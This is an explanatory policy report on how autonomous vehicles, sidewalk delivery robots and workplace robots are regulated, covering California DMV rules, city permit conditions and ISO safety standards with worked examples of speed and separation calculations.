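**Deployment** lets the company offer a service to the public. The DMV must approve a complete application if it is satisfied that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Inside Global Tech points out that the regulation doesn't define that phrase. For driverless vehicles, the DMV must also give 30 days' public notice before approval.

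Applicants must describe their safety case from the first phase onward. The description has to cover five areas:

- functional safety, which concerns faults such as a dead sensor
- the safety of the intended function, which concerns mistakes that a car makes when nothing is broken
- risks specific to machine learning
- cybersecurity
- day-to-day operations.

It also has to include details such as how the company handles test failures and the average and longest delays in the link between a driverless car and its remote staff. The department may bring in outside experts to review it.

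This description can go out of date. An earlier draft would have required companies to send an update within 10 business days of any material change. According to the California DMV statement of reasons, the department dropped the requirement after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that constant updates would be a burden. Companies now supply a description when they submit an application or when the department asks. Testing permits last two years, but deployment permits don't expire, so a company that never expands might never have to send another description unless the department requests one.

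### Changes that need a new approval

A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it adds a new area, type of road or vehicle model, changes its days or hours, or removes a restricted condition. It must also apply before it raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph. A company approved for 35 mph could therefore go to 50 mph on the same types of road without applying again, which would double each car's kinetic energy in a crash.

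The list has two larger gaps, the first of which is fleet size. The company states its expected fleet size in the safety case, but growing from 100 cars to 1,000 doesn't require a new application. The notice to local authorities must include the number of vehicles during driverless testing but not during deployment, when the number matters most. If stalled cars from a fleet of 100 block a bus lane once a month, a fleet of 1,000 with the same failure rate would block one about every three days. The DMV can reduce a fleet as an enforcement measure, but only after something has gone wrong.

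The other gap is that a new software version doesn't by itself require a new approval, although it may change how the car drives more than a new vehicle model does. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' group, told the department that companies sometimes update software several times a day during testing and that reporting every version would be impractical. That objection is fair, but it is weaker against reporting only the few releases each year that change how a car in public service detects people or chooses when to stop.

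### Route limits for trucks

Until April 2026, California barred driverless vehicles above 10,000 pounds. It now requires more test mileage for them than for lighter vehicles. This is easy to justify for the heaviest trucks, since a fully loaded 80,000-pound truck carries about 16 times as much kinetic energy as a driverless taxi at the same speed. But the heavier class starts at 10,001 pounds, so a delivery van of that weight needs ten times the test mileage of a van one pound lighter.

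Unlike cars, trucks without a safety driver may use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as freight hubs, warehouses, charging stations and maintenance yards. A direct route is the most efficient path between two such places, without unnecessary stops or detours. According to the California DMV's statement of reasons, this rule is meant to keep trucks away from complicated settings such as residential neighborhoods, school zones and urban cores.

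Suppose a warehouse is half a mile from a freeway along a 25 mph street. A driverless truck may use that street if it is the direct way in. It must not cut through the next neighborhood to avoid a queue, even if the navigation software predicts a faster trip. When police or road crews order a detour, remote staff must follow their directions. The company can't choose an alternate route using only a consumer map app, which might not show low bridges or weight limits.

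The department had planned to make companies submit every specific route, but dropped the idea after they said the list would be hard to maintain as they grew. The notice to local authorities must still list the public roads that the trucks will use. Driverless trucks still may not carry bulk liquids, oversize loads or hazardous materials that require a warning placard, and household movers can't use them.

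Truck companies can count miles driven in other states toward their required testing if the department finds the conditions comparable in such things as road type, speed, climate and signs. Companies testing light vehicles must drive all their required miles under a California permit. A truck developer can therefore do 80% of its required testing in Texas, while a taxi company with ten million miles in Phoenix can't count any of them toward testing in Los Angeles. The truck rule is easier to defend because it gives credit for relevant experience and still requires a minimum amount of local driving. Kodiak Robotics, a truck developer, welcomed the rules in Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

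### How Waymo expanded to San Diego and Sacramento

On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved the Ojai and expanded Waymo's territory to more of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento. The permitted road types, speeds, weather and hours stayed as they had been since March 2025.

On January 28, 2026, Waymo sent the utilities commission an updated passenger safety plan. Commission staff checked whether it covered subjects such as how riders identify the right car and call for help, and how the service accommodates disabled passengers.

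The public had 20 days to respond. Supporters sent 29 responses, while San Diego's transit agency and its taxi advisory committee both protested. Waymo replied that neither had disputed that its plan was complete, and staff eventually rejected both protests.

Staff didn't send their own questions until May 1. They asked how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders during a major disruption. Huneycutt reports that Waymo answered on May 15 and that nobody protested during a second, shorter comment period. The commission approved the plan on August 14, and Waymo could start paid service in the new areas the same day.

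| Expansion | DMV approval | Filing with the commission | Commission staff approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 2025 |
| San Diego, Sacramento, other areas and the Ojai | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 |

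The commission's part took six weeks in 2024 and more than six months in 2026, but the extra time produced useful information about children and disruptions.

The DMV gave its approval five months before the new rules. For the same request, it would now require a new description of the safety case and at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain. The mileage threshold applies to each application, not each city, so Waymo could meet it once for San Diego and Sacramento together. Fifty test cars each driving 150 miles a day could drive that distance in less than four days.

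### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has written a more specific safety standard into law but has been slower to put it into effect. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall than they would be without those vehicles. The government then authorizes a vehicle to drive itself in stated locations and circumstances, which serve the same purpose as California's operational design domain. The Act itself sets no minimum number of test miles.

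Careful and competent drivers are a tougher comparison than average ones, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. They are also harder to measure, because crash records cover everyone who drives and no authority keeps a separate count for careful drivers. A regulator could estimate that count by removing crashes that involved alcohol or speeding, or could compare what the car does in recorded situations with what a good driver would do. Both methods involve judgment, but they at least give the company and the regulator a shared comparison to argue about, which California's "unreasonable risk" standard does not.

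Britain also gives local government more power over taxi services. To run a service resembling a taxi, an operator needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. San Francisco and San Diego have no equivalent power.

The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 ministers brought forward the permits for passenger services to spring 2026, so that companies could run small commercial pilots without a safety driver before the rest of the Act took effect. On that timetable, full authorization was still at least half a year away in late 2026, and the "careful and competent" standard had not yet been used to decide whether any company could operate at scale.

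### The dispute over fixed mileage

The best argument for a fixed minimum mileage is that anyone can check whether a company has driven 50,000 miles, while a skilled applicant can make a weak safety case sound strong. The minimum also stops a well-connected company from getting a driverless permit after a few weeks of impressive demonstrations.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2025) accepted the idea of a minimum mileage but called for at least 1 million miles. It calculated that 100 cars driving 25 miles a day would reach 50,000 miles in 20 days, so a company could complete both phases in less than two months. Traffic on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge covers more than 50,000 miles in a single morning rush.

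The authority also cited Cruise, whose car dragged a pedestrian in 2023 after the company had tested for millions of miles. The case shows that a serious defect can remain after extensive testing, but it also undermines the proposed remedy, since Cruise had already driven more than a million miles. A higher threshold would burden small companies most. A fleet of 1,000 cars each driving 150 miles a day could cover a million miles in a week, while the 100 cars in the authority's example would take more than a year.

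Industry groups objected for other reasons. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that a car serving a large, crowded city should face stricter requirements than one on a closed suburban loop. In a letter on the revised rules, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG) objected that small changes, such as different hours or a few more local roads, could trigger another 250,000 miles of testing. The final rules keep that figure for trucks, which seems excessive if the only change is starting an hour earlier. Further testing is reasonable for a move from daytime to night driving, though most of it should take place at night.

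The rules deal only partly with the problem of easy miles. Companies must test "throughout" the intended domain, and truck companies must also test in all the conditions in which they intend to operate. But the rules set no minimum mileage for each type of road or time of day. Suppose a company drives 47,500 miles in quiet suburbs by day and 2,500 downtown at night. It has reached 50,000 miles and can claim to have covered the whole domain. By the 3/n rule, however, even if it made no serious errors downtown at night, it couldn't rule out a rate of one every 833 miles there.

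The DMV could fix much of this without another rewrite, because it can already ask applicants for any other information it needs to assess safety. It could request test mileage by road type, speed range and time of day, and the number of encounters with hazards such as school buses and work zones. If a company had driven only 5% of its test miles downtown at night but would run 40% of its service there at night, the DMV could refuse to approve downtown night service until the company had done more testing in those conditions.

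## Admitting robots to sidewalks and public buildings

California's cities cannot decide where driverless cars operate, but they have much more control over delivery robots because the robots use sidewalks that the cities manage. In other states, state law can reduce that control. Virginia gives the robots the same rights and responsibilities as pedestrians, according to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*. Wessling (2021), in *Toronto considers banning sidewalk robots*, counted 21 states that had legalized the robots in some form, including Pennsylvania, where they can travel at up to 12 mph.

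Without a state law, a city that has no rules on delivery robots in effect allows them. Serve Robotics began deliveries in Glendale, next to Los Angeles, in January 2025. Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reported that the city had no ordinance about delivery robots and that nothing in the law prohibited them. *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology* (Kovacic, Marvin and While, 2024) sorts California cities' responses into prohibitive, permissive and collaborative. The detailed conditions matter more than the category, since a permit with a low enough cap is close to a ban.

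### Conditions a city can set

Most of the Washington, D.C., examples below come from *Personal Delivery Devices*, a page by the District's transport department (DDOT). The Boston examples come from the city's *Sidewalk delivery robots*, which describes what the city asks of applicants. The width rule is an illustration.

| Condition | Example | How it can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk width | No robots where the clear path is under 6 feet | A café table narrows the path after the city has measured it |
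| Speed | 10 mph in Washington, about 5 mph in Boston | A stationary robot can still block a ramp |
| Weight | 90 pounds without cargo in Washington, 150 with cargo in Boston | A limit that leaves out cargo understates the moving weight |
| Fleet cap | 25 robots per company at first in Washington, 12 in Boston's first tests | Several companies can crowd the same block |
| Excluded places and times | No robots in Boston during parades or between midnight and 5 a.m. | The company may not hear about a small event |
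| Insurance | At least $100,000 of liability cover in Arlington | One serious injury can cost more |
| Right of way | Robots in Washington must always yield to pedestrians | A robot may "yield" by stopping in someone's path |
| Data sharing | Companies in Washington must report injuries and property damage | Nobody reports the person who gave up and turned back |
| Expiry date | Chicago's pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts | The council can extend it without studying the results |

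Cities should set speed and weight limits together because both affect how hard a robot hits someone in a collision. An unloaded 90-pound robot at Washington's limit of 10 mph carries about 410 joules of kinetic energy, while a 150-pound robot at 5 mph, which Boston allows, carries about 170.

A width rule should apply to the narrowest point of the path. The US Access Board, a federal agency that writes accessibility guidelines, calls for at least 4 feet of clear path on public sidewalks. A robot 2 feet wide leaves 4 feet clear on an empty 6-foot sidewalk, but only 2 feet beside a café table that takes up another 2 feet, which is too narrow for a wheelchair.

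A citywide fleet cap doesn't prevent local crowding either. On August 31, 2026, a cluster of robots from Coco Robotics, Serve's main competitor in Chicago, clogged a sidewalk there. Coco told reporters that a deployment error had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A limit on robots per block would address this more directly.

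Advertising complicates the rules because companies can earn money by leaving a robot with ads where people are, which is where it is most in the way. Los Angeles is considering replacing its flat permit fee with a fee for each trip, partly because companies have started to show ads, according to LAist's *Delivery bots*. Miami-Dade County is considering restrictions on idling, speed and where the robots can go, according to Cabrera's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026).

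### Near-bans and small starts

San Francisco set some of the tightest limits on delivery robots. In December 2017 it barred them from most sidewalks and created a testing permit for the rest. The permit allowed nine robots citywide and three per company, at up to 3 mph, with a person nearby. Paying someone to walk with a robot cancels most of the savings from using one. Wessling reports that no company operated there until 2019, when the city gave its first permit to Postmates' robot business, which later became Serve. The limits protected pedestrians, but they also kept the city from learning much about how a hundred robots would affect its sidewalks.

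In 2021, Toronto's accessibility committee proposed a ban in response to a ten-year pilot program that would have let robots onto sidewalks. The pilot's conditions included a speed limit of 10 km/h (about 6 mph), audible signals, insurance and a duty to yield. The committee was concerned that, even under those conditions, the robots would endanger older people, children and people with low vision or mobility. Toronto adopted the ban that year, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*.

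Washington takes a useful middle course by admitting delivery robots in stages. DDOT's *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices* (2026) announced permits for Serve and Coco in July 2026. For the first three months, each company may operate up to 25 robots in a zone of up to one square mile. It can then expand if it has met the permit's terms. Before getting a permit, companies had to pass a field test of how their robots interact with pedestrians with disabilities. The test's value depends on where it takes place, because a robot that gives way on a wide plaza may still wait in the wrong spot at a street corner.

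### Chicago's pilot and the bus shelters

Chicago's council approved a pilot in September 2022. Companies may operate only in specified zones and need an Emerging Business Permit, which the city uses for businesses that fit no existing license. Coco started in late 2024 and Serve in September 2025. By spring 2026 they had about 100 robots in the city.

On March 22, 2026, a Serve delivery robot drove through the glass side of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town neighborhood. Two days later, a Coco robot shattered another shelter a few miles away. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* reports that nobody was hurt and that the city said the companies were responsible for repair costs.

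The companies gave different explanations in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), an article on the website of a University of Pennsylvania robotics laboratory. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at the same time. Coco's Carl Hansen said that its crash "was not a sensor malfunction". He said that dull light made the glass hard to detect, and that a remote operator decided to steer around a post by going through the shelter.

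Coco blames a person for the final mistake, but its explanation also involves glass that the robot's sensors could hardly detect. Both crashes happened under cloudy skies at about 35°F. Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, suspected that changes in light and reflection contributed, and noted that winter dirt and snow make glass easier to detect. If none of Serve's three sensors can detect clear glass, they don't provide three independent chances to avoid it. One of Kumar's doctoral students is working on an ultrasonic sensor, which would help because sound doesn't pass through the glass.

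Serve has since made its robots slow down near bus shelters, and Coco has told its operators never to drive through one. A city could require both companies to mark every shelter on their maps as off-limits, whether a person or software is steering. Human control alone is a weak safeguard. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Council writes new rules for remote controlled delivery vehicles* describes an earlier motion in Santa Monica for a moratorium on autonomous delivery vehicles that exempted human-piloted ones. A similar rule in Chicago might well have exempted the robot in the second crash.

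Chicago didn't pause its program after the crashes. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose". Residents had petitioned for a pause, and Alderman Daniel La Spata had stopped expansion in the 1st Ward, which may explain why some accounts describe a citywide halt. La Spata announced that hold before the crashes, after a survey in which about 83% of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion. Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026) reported that Coco kept its existing service east of Wood Street. Respondents were probably more annoyed by the robots than their neighbors were, but that seems unlikely to fully explain so large a majority.

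In early December 2026 the pilot was still running and expanding. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reported that Serve had added an area with more than 48,000 residents. The pilot won't continue past May 2027 unless the council acts, according to the city's description of the program, which the Aldermanic Office of the Third Ward shared with residents in *3rd Ward E-News for 1/20/26* (2026).

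This deadline requires supporters to act, because the robots must leave if the council does nothing. But Chicago has moved such a deadline before. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022) described the permits as non-renewable and lasting two years. In May 2025 a council committee took up an ordinance to give Coco two more years. McDevitt's *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit* (2025) reports that a city spokesperson said this would allow more time to test the business. An expiry date works better if the city also decides in advance which results would justify an extension.

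### Glendale's proposed moratorium

Butcher reported in *Delivery Robots Halted in the City* that Glendale's council voted 3–2 on March 31, 2026, to "bring back" a moratorium on delivery robots. The phrase meant that staff would prepare a proposal for a later vote. But Restaurant Business reported that the council had approved the moratorium itself. Serve said it was disappointed by the "decision to pause operations" and was moving robots to nearby areas.

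But the moratorium never took effect. In May a television crew followed a Serve robot on a delivery in downtown Glendale (Fisher, 2026, *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands*). In July the council declined to adopt a moratorium and voted 3–2 to develop a citywide pilot (Butcher, *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*). Staff had recommended a one-year trial in a defined area with 25 robots for each of the two companies. The details still had to come back to the council.

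At the March meeting, councilmember Vartan Gharpetian asked how many robots there were and where they had come from. Cities could avoid that situation with a one-page rule requiring each company to tell the city, before starting, how many robots it will bring, where they will go and whom to call when one breaks down.

### Wheelchair users and the curb ramp

In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street. A Starship delivery robot was standing on the curb ramp at the far side. Ackerman later wrote that the robot didn't move as the traffic light was changing, so she had to force her chair up the curb next to the ramp, which is painful and can leave a wheelchair stuck halfway. The university paused the robots and later let them return.

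The robot never touched Ackerman, so a count of collisions would not include the case. A robot waiting to cross may well stop at the ramp because it needs the ramp too. A pedestrian who can step off a curb can walk around the robot, but a wheelchair user may have no other way out of the road.

Robots still obstruct people with disabilities. A Glendale councilmember described a robot with a missing wheel that was blocking an accessible ramp. CBS News reported that obstruction was the most common theme in Chicago residents' complaints to the petition's organizer, Josh Robertson, and that those affected included people using wheelchairs, walkers and crutches. The robot that Fisher's crew followed displayed a message asking someone to press the crosswalk button. Not everyone can reach the button easily, and the robot may stand at the corner, where people need the ramp, until someone helps.

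Field studies that measure how robots affect disabled pedestrians are scarce. The closest evidence comes from a 2024 study in which Hannah Pelikan, Stuart Reeves and Marina Cantarutti analyzed video of delivery robots on public streets. They found that the robots got through largely because people made room, often without seeming to notice. Robertson described the same reflex when his family met a robot in Chicago and "instinctively got out of its way". A low collision rate may therefore reflect pedestrians' agility as well as the robot's quality. People who can't see the robot or move aside quickly are less able to avoid a collision this way.

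Companies reply that robots can also help disabled people, as Tiny Mile argued when it withdrew its robots during the debate in Toronto. Cheaper delivery helps people who find it hard to get to a restaurant. However, the customer usually has to come outside and lift the food out of the robot, while a human courier can carry it upstairs to the door.

A city can deal with most of this without banning robots. It could prohibit them from waiting on or directly in front of a curb ramp, require the company to remove a disabled robot within a set time, and demand a log of every stop near a ramp that lasted more than perhaps ten seconds. The robots already track their own position, so the log should be cheap to produce. It would also let the city count blocked ramps without relying on complaints.

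### The companies' case

Jonas Pierce of Coco told Culver City's council that it makes no sense to use a two-ton car to carry a one-pound burrito for under a mile, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026). His argument is very strong on the severity of a crash. A two-ton car at 25 mph has about 113,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than 600 times as much as a 150-pound robot at 5 mph, so someone hit by the robot would be much better off.

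Pedestrians come much closer to delivery robots than to most cars. Government Technology reported that a 33-year-old Chicago man needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot in fall 2025. Serve said that the person "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim. CBS News described what may be the same accident, in which Anthony Jonas stumbled over a robot and cut an eyelid on the safety flag meant to make it visible. Serve's comment suggests that a company may miss an injury if it relies on what its staff or cameras can see.

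The two available incident counts measure different things, and neither gives a reliable injury rate. Coco and Serve reported a handful of safety incidents in Chicago in 2025, over nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles. City incident records also included a robot in a canal and three that had been flipped over, so the total mixes harm to people with harm to robots. Hoodline reported that the petition organizer had collected hundreds of incident reports, but these came from people who had sought out a petition, and many concerned obstruction, which companies may not have to report.

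The companies also argue that robots replace car trips. Serve told Glendale's council that its 20,000 deliveries there since January 2025 meant 20,000 fewer car trips. The city's survey gives this some support, since restaurants using the robots reported little effect on the number of orders, which should have risen if the robots had mainly created new ones. But the survey covered only 13 such restaurants, and some of the replaced deliveries would have gone by bicycle or shared a car trip with another order.

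Transporting the robots also requires driving. Fisher reports that workers load Serve's Glendale robots each night and take them to a depot in North Hollywood, roughly 10 miles away. By Serve's figures, the robots make about 36 deliveries a day. Each is no more than 1.5 miles, so together they would replace up to 54 miles of driving, or 108 if every courier drove back empty. One van making a round trip each morning and night would add 40 miles. The robots probably still reduce driving, especially if the van serves other neighborhoods on the way, but by less than Serve claims.

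Kashani also argues that fewer car trips make the city safer. At 1.5 miles each, 20,000 car trips come to 30,000 miles. At the 2013 national rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, driving that far would lead to about 0.02 injuries. City streets are more dangerous than the average road, but even five times the national rate would give only about 0.1. Chicago's robots covered a similar distance in 2025, and at least one person needed stitches for a cut eyelid. One injury is too few to show that robots are more dangerous than cars, and car crashes often cause much worse injuries. Still, the safety benefit of replacing these trips is so small that a few falls could cancel it.

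The environmental claim is easier to believe but hard to check. Serve and Coco told Culver City that their model can cut local delivery emissions by an average of 16%, according to the city's *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026* (2026). The city approved a one-year pilot at that meeting. The city could test the claim by asking delivery apps how they made deliveries of under 1.5 miles before and after the robots arrived, and by counting the vans.

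### Hospitals, shops and other buildings

Indoors, the building's owner usually decides whether to admit a robot. A hospital can keep robots out of the emergency department, give patients priority in the elevators and stop deliveries during visiting hours. It can change those rules the same day if they don't work. Disability law still applies, so a shop can't let a shelf-scanning robot block the only aisle wide enough for a wheelchair.

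The main safety standard for these robots is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch and carry, machines that assist a person's movement and machines that carry people. It requires the maker to identify hazards such as collisions, tipping over and unexpected starts, and to reduce them through design, protective functions and instructions. It excludes industrial robots, medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 km/h (about 12 mph). The revision widens the scope to service robots in general, so it better fits a cleaning robot in a mall or a delivery robot in a hotel.

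An owner can ask the supplier for evidence that a robot meets the standard, but that evidence mostly covers the machine and its intended use. The owner still has to check the building, ideally by following the robot along its whole route at the busiest time of day with someone who uses a wheelchair.

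## Setting conditions for robots beside workers

A factory or warehouse robot usually needs no permit, so the employer uses its own risk assessment to decide where the robot may go, how fast it may move and who may come near it. The employer often does this with an integrator, a company that installs robots and connects them to other machines. The main standard they use is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the whole installation, including the gripper, the workpiece and the program. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access.

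The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. An arm that is harmless when it stacks foam blocks is dangerous when it holds a knife. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that people who believe "collaborative" robots are inherently safe may take too few precautions.

### A risk assessment, step by step

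Suppose a small manufacturer wants a robot arm to load metal parts into a cutting machine. The arm moves at full speed behind a fence and slows down to place finished parts on an open tray, where an employee collects them.

The assessors first list everything people will do near the arm. OSHA's technical manual says the choice of safeguards should be based on an analysis of programming and maintenance as well as normal use. The staff who clean and repair the machine should help write the list because they know which sensors get dirty and which parts jam. The assessors then rate how badly each task could hurt someone, how often it exposes them to that danger, and whether they could get out of the way.

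| Task | Worst likely harm | Exposure | Chance of avoiding it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking parts from the tray | Bruised hand | Hundreds of times a shift | Good, since the arm is slow and in view | Rounded gripper, limits on speed and force |
| Clearing a jam | Crushed hand or head | Twice a week | Poor, since the arm can restart suddenly | Power locked off before anyone reaches in |
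| Cleaning a sensor | Crushed head or chest | Once a week | Poor | Sensor moved outside the fence |
| Watching the arm run after a repair | Crushed head or chest | Once a month | Poor for anyone inside the fence | A window to watch from, and a gate that stops the arm |
| Sweeping up at night | Bruise or fall | Every night | Good if the cleaner knows the arm can move | Power off at the end of the shift |

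If a safeguard depends on electronics, the ratings also determine how reliable it must be. ISO 13849, a standard for safety controls, grades reliability from a to e. For a hazard that could cause permanent injury, arises rarely and leaves little chance of escape, its method gives level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A company running 1,000 arms nonstop would reach a million hours in six weeks, compared with 114 years for a single arm.

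The strongest safeguard is a design that removes the hazard. Fences and devices that stop the robot come next, followed by training, warnings and procedures. For example, moving a sensor outside the fence is better than training people to clean it safely inside, because nobody then has to go in. Employers are often tempted to start with the weakest safeguards, since a warning sign is cheap and doesn't slow production.

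The assessors then check the installed robot. They time how long it takes to stop from top speed while carrying its heaviest load, measure the force of contact with a gauge, and approach from every side to see whether the sensors react. They should also check that whoever presses the reset button can see the whole fenced area. If a learned model controls the arm, nobody can list every movement it might make, so the assessors should assume the most dangerous movement that the separate, safety-rated limits on speed, force and space would allow.

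A new gripper, a heavier part or a bench moved a few inches can invalidate the risk assessment, so it has to be repeated after each change. This can discourage companies from improving a working setup. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, tested a camera system that suggests better safety distances. Only two companies took part, and both were reluctant to change a setup that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change meant a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a survey of German integrators in which only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a working installation with new data. An employer can reduce the work by recording the reason for each safeguard, so that after a gripper change, only the parts of the assessment that depend on the gripper have to be redone.

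### Limiting the force of contact

One way for robots and workers to share space is to allow contact but keep it too weak to hurt anyone. ISO calls this power and force limiting. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set contact limits for each region of the body, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 carries them over unchanged.

Zanella and colleagues trace the limits largely to a study at the University of Mainz, which measured how much slow pressure 100 healthy adults could take on 29 parts of the body before they felt pain. For impacts shorter than half a second, the limits are at least twice as high, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. Pain is a cautious threshold, since it usually starts before injury, but older or ill workers might tolerate less than the healthy volunteers did.

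To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, and at that moment both masses are moving at the same speed. The kinetic energy lost by then is ½ × m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) × v², and the energy stored in the spring is F² / 2k. Setting these equal gives the highest safe speed:

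v = (F / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its load, so a robot arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg workpiece counts as 10 kg. A forearm counts as 2 kg. If the forearm's force limit is 320 newtons in a brief impact and its stiffness is 40,000 newtons per meter (both assumed here), the robot arm can move at up to 1.24 m/s.

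That result holds only if the forearm can recoil. A forearm resting against a bench behaves like a very large mass, and the speed limit drops to 0.51 m/s. If the robot also keeps pressing, the force limit for lasting contact applies. In this example it is half as high, which lowers the speed limit to 0.25 m/s. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes brief from lasting contact only by the force limit. For a trapped body part, Zanella and colleagues recommend using the stricter mass calculation as well. Moving the bench out of the arm's reach could therefore let the robot work several times faster.

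The shape of the tool matters as much as the weight of the arm. The force limit is a pressure limit multiplied by the area of contact, so halving the area halves the safe speed. For a blade or needle, the area is so small that this method is of little use. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests by the German Aerospace Center in which tools such as a screwdriver or a knife, held by a lightweight arm, penetrated deep into soft tissue when the arm's collision detection was off.

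### Keeping a separation distance

The other main way to share space is to stop the robot before anyone can reach it, which ISO calls speed and separation monitoring. A laser scanner or another sensor detects people as they approach, and the robot must stop if they come closer than a set distance. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods...*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

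S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table explains each term and gives assumed values for a person walking at 1.6 m/s (about 3.6 mph) toward a robot moving at 1.0 m/s.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and stops (S_h) | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| The robot moves before it starts to brake (S_r) | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
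| The robot moves while it brakes (S_s) | Stopping distance | 0.15 m |
| The person reaches past the point of detection (C), and the sensors misjudge the person's position (Z_d) or the robot's (Z_r) | Combined allowance | 0.30 m |
| Total | | 1.19 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, so slow sensing increases it considerably. If a camera system took 0.5 seconds to react rather than 0.1, the distance would grow to 2.23 m. Doubling the robot's speed with the same braking force would increase it almost as much, to 2.22 m. The formula also uses a walking speed for the person. Someone running at 3 m/s would need 1.75 m, so an employer whose staff sometimes run, for example to catch a falling load, should allow for the higher speed.

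A larger zone lets the robot move faster, but it can still reduce production because passersby enter it more often and each entry stops the robot. Bajrami and colleagues recorded where people walked around two working robot cells over several shifts, then calculated how many stops each possible zone would have caused. In one cell, they could reduce the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m and still meet the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, but two cells are too few to predict the gain elsewhere.

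The result of the formula must remain the minimum, however often people visit. A map of where people usually stand will show few visits from a technician who comes once a month, yet that technician may be in the most danger.

Employers can also combine the two methods. When a person comes near, Bricher and Müller's experimental system slows the robot to a speed that meets the contact limits instead of stopping it. This shortened a screwdriving task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe the work as a feasibility study, and the system isn't a certified safety system. Both methods assume that a stopped robot is safe, which may not be true of a humanoid.

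### Driverless trucks

A fixed arm endangers only people within its reach, while a driverless truck can endanger people throughout the building. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a summary of the standard's scope, ISO 10218-2 does not cover the movement of robots mounted on driverless trucks or other mobile platforms. An employer who puts an arm on a wheeled base therefore needs separate standards for each, and someone has to assess what happens when both move at once.

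ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks and their control systems, requires the trucks to detect people in their path and brake. It also sets safety conditions for the site. A truck can run at its normal speed where the route has enough clear space on both sides, usually at least 0.5 m. Where a person could get trapped between the truck and a wall or rack, the employer has to treat the route as a hazard zone, with measures such as warnings and a much lower speed. In some areas the only safe option is to keep people out.

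Slowing down is particularly effective because braking distance rises with the square of speed. A truck that takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 1.43 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, but about 0.11 m from 0.3 m/s. A heavy load or a wet floor can lengthen both distances, so the employer should test the truck fully loaded on the worst part of the floor.

The layout can also become less safe after approval. If staff leave pallets along a route that had 0.5 m of clearance, a truck could crush someone there, even though the truck and its software have not changed. Painted lines help, but a daily check of the narrowest points is more reliable.

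### Injuries during repairs and troubleshooting

Repair and cleaning take up little of a robot's working life but account for many robot-related deaths at work. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a federal census of workplace deaths for terms such as "robot" and "driverless", read each description and confirmed 41 deaths. The records of 24 (59%) mentioned maintenance. Seventeen of those records described the work, and in 12 of them the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

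The records don't include the hours people spent on each kind of work, which are needed to compare the risks. If maintenance made up 5% of the time people spent near robots, an hour of it would have been about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work. Maintenance was recorded in 8 of 19 deaths before 2005 and 16 of 22 afterward. Some of that increase may come from better records, since the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011.

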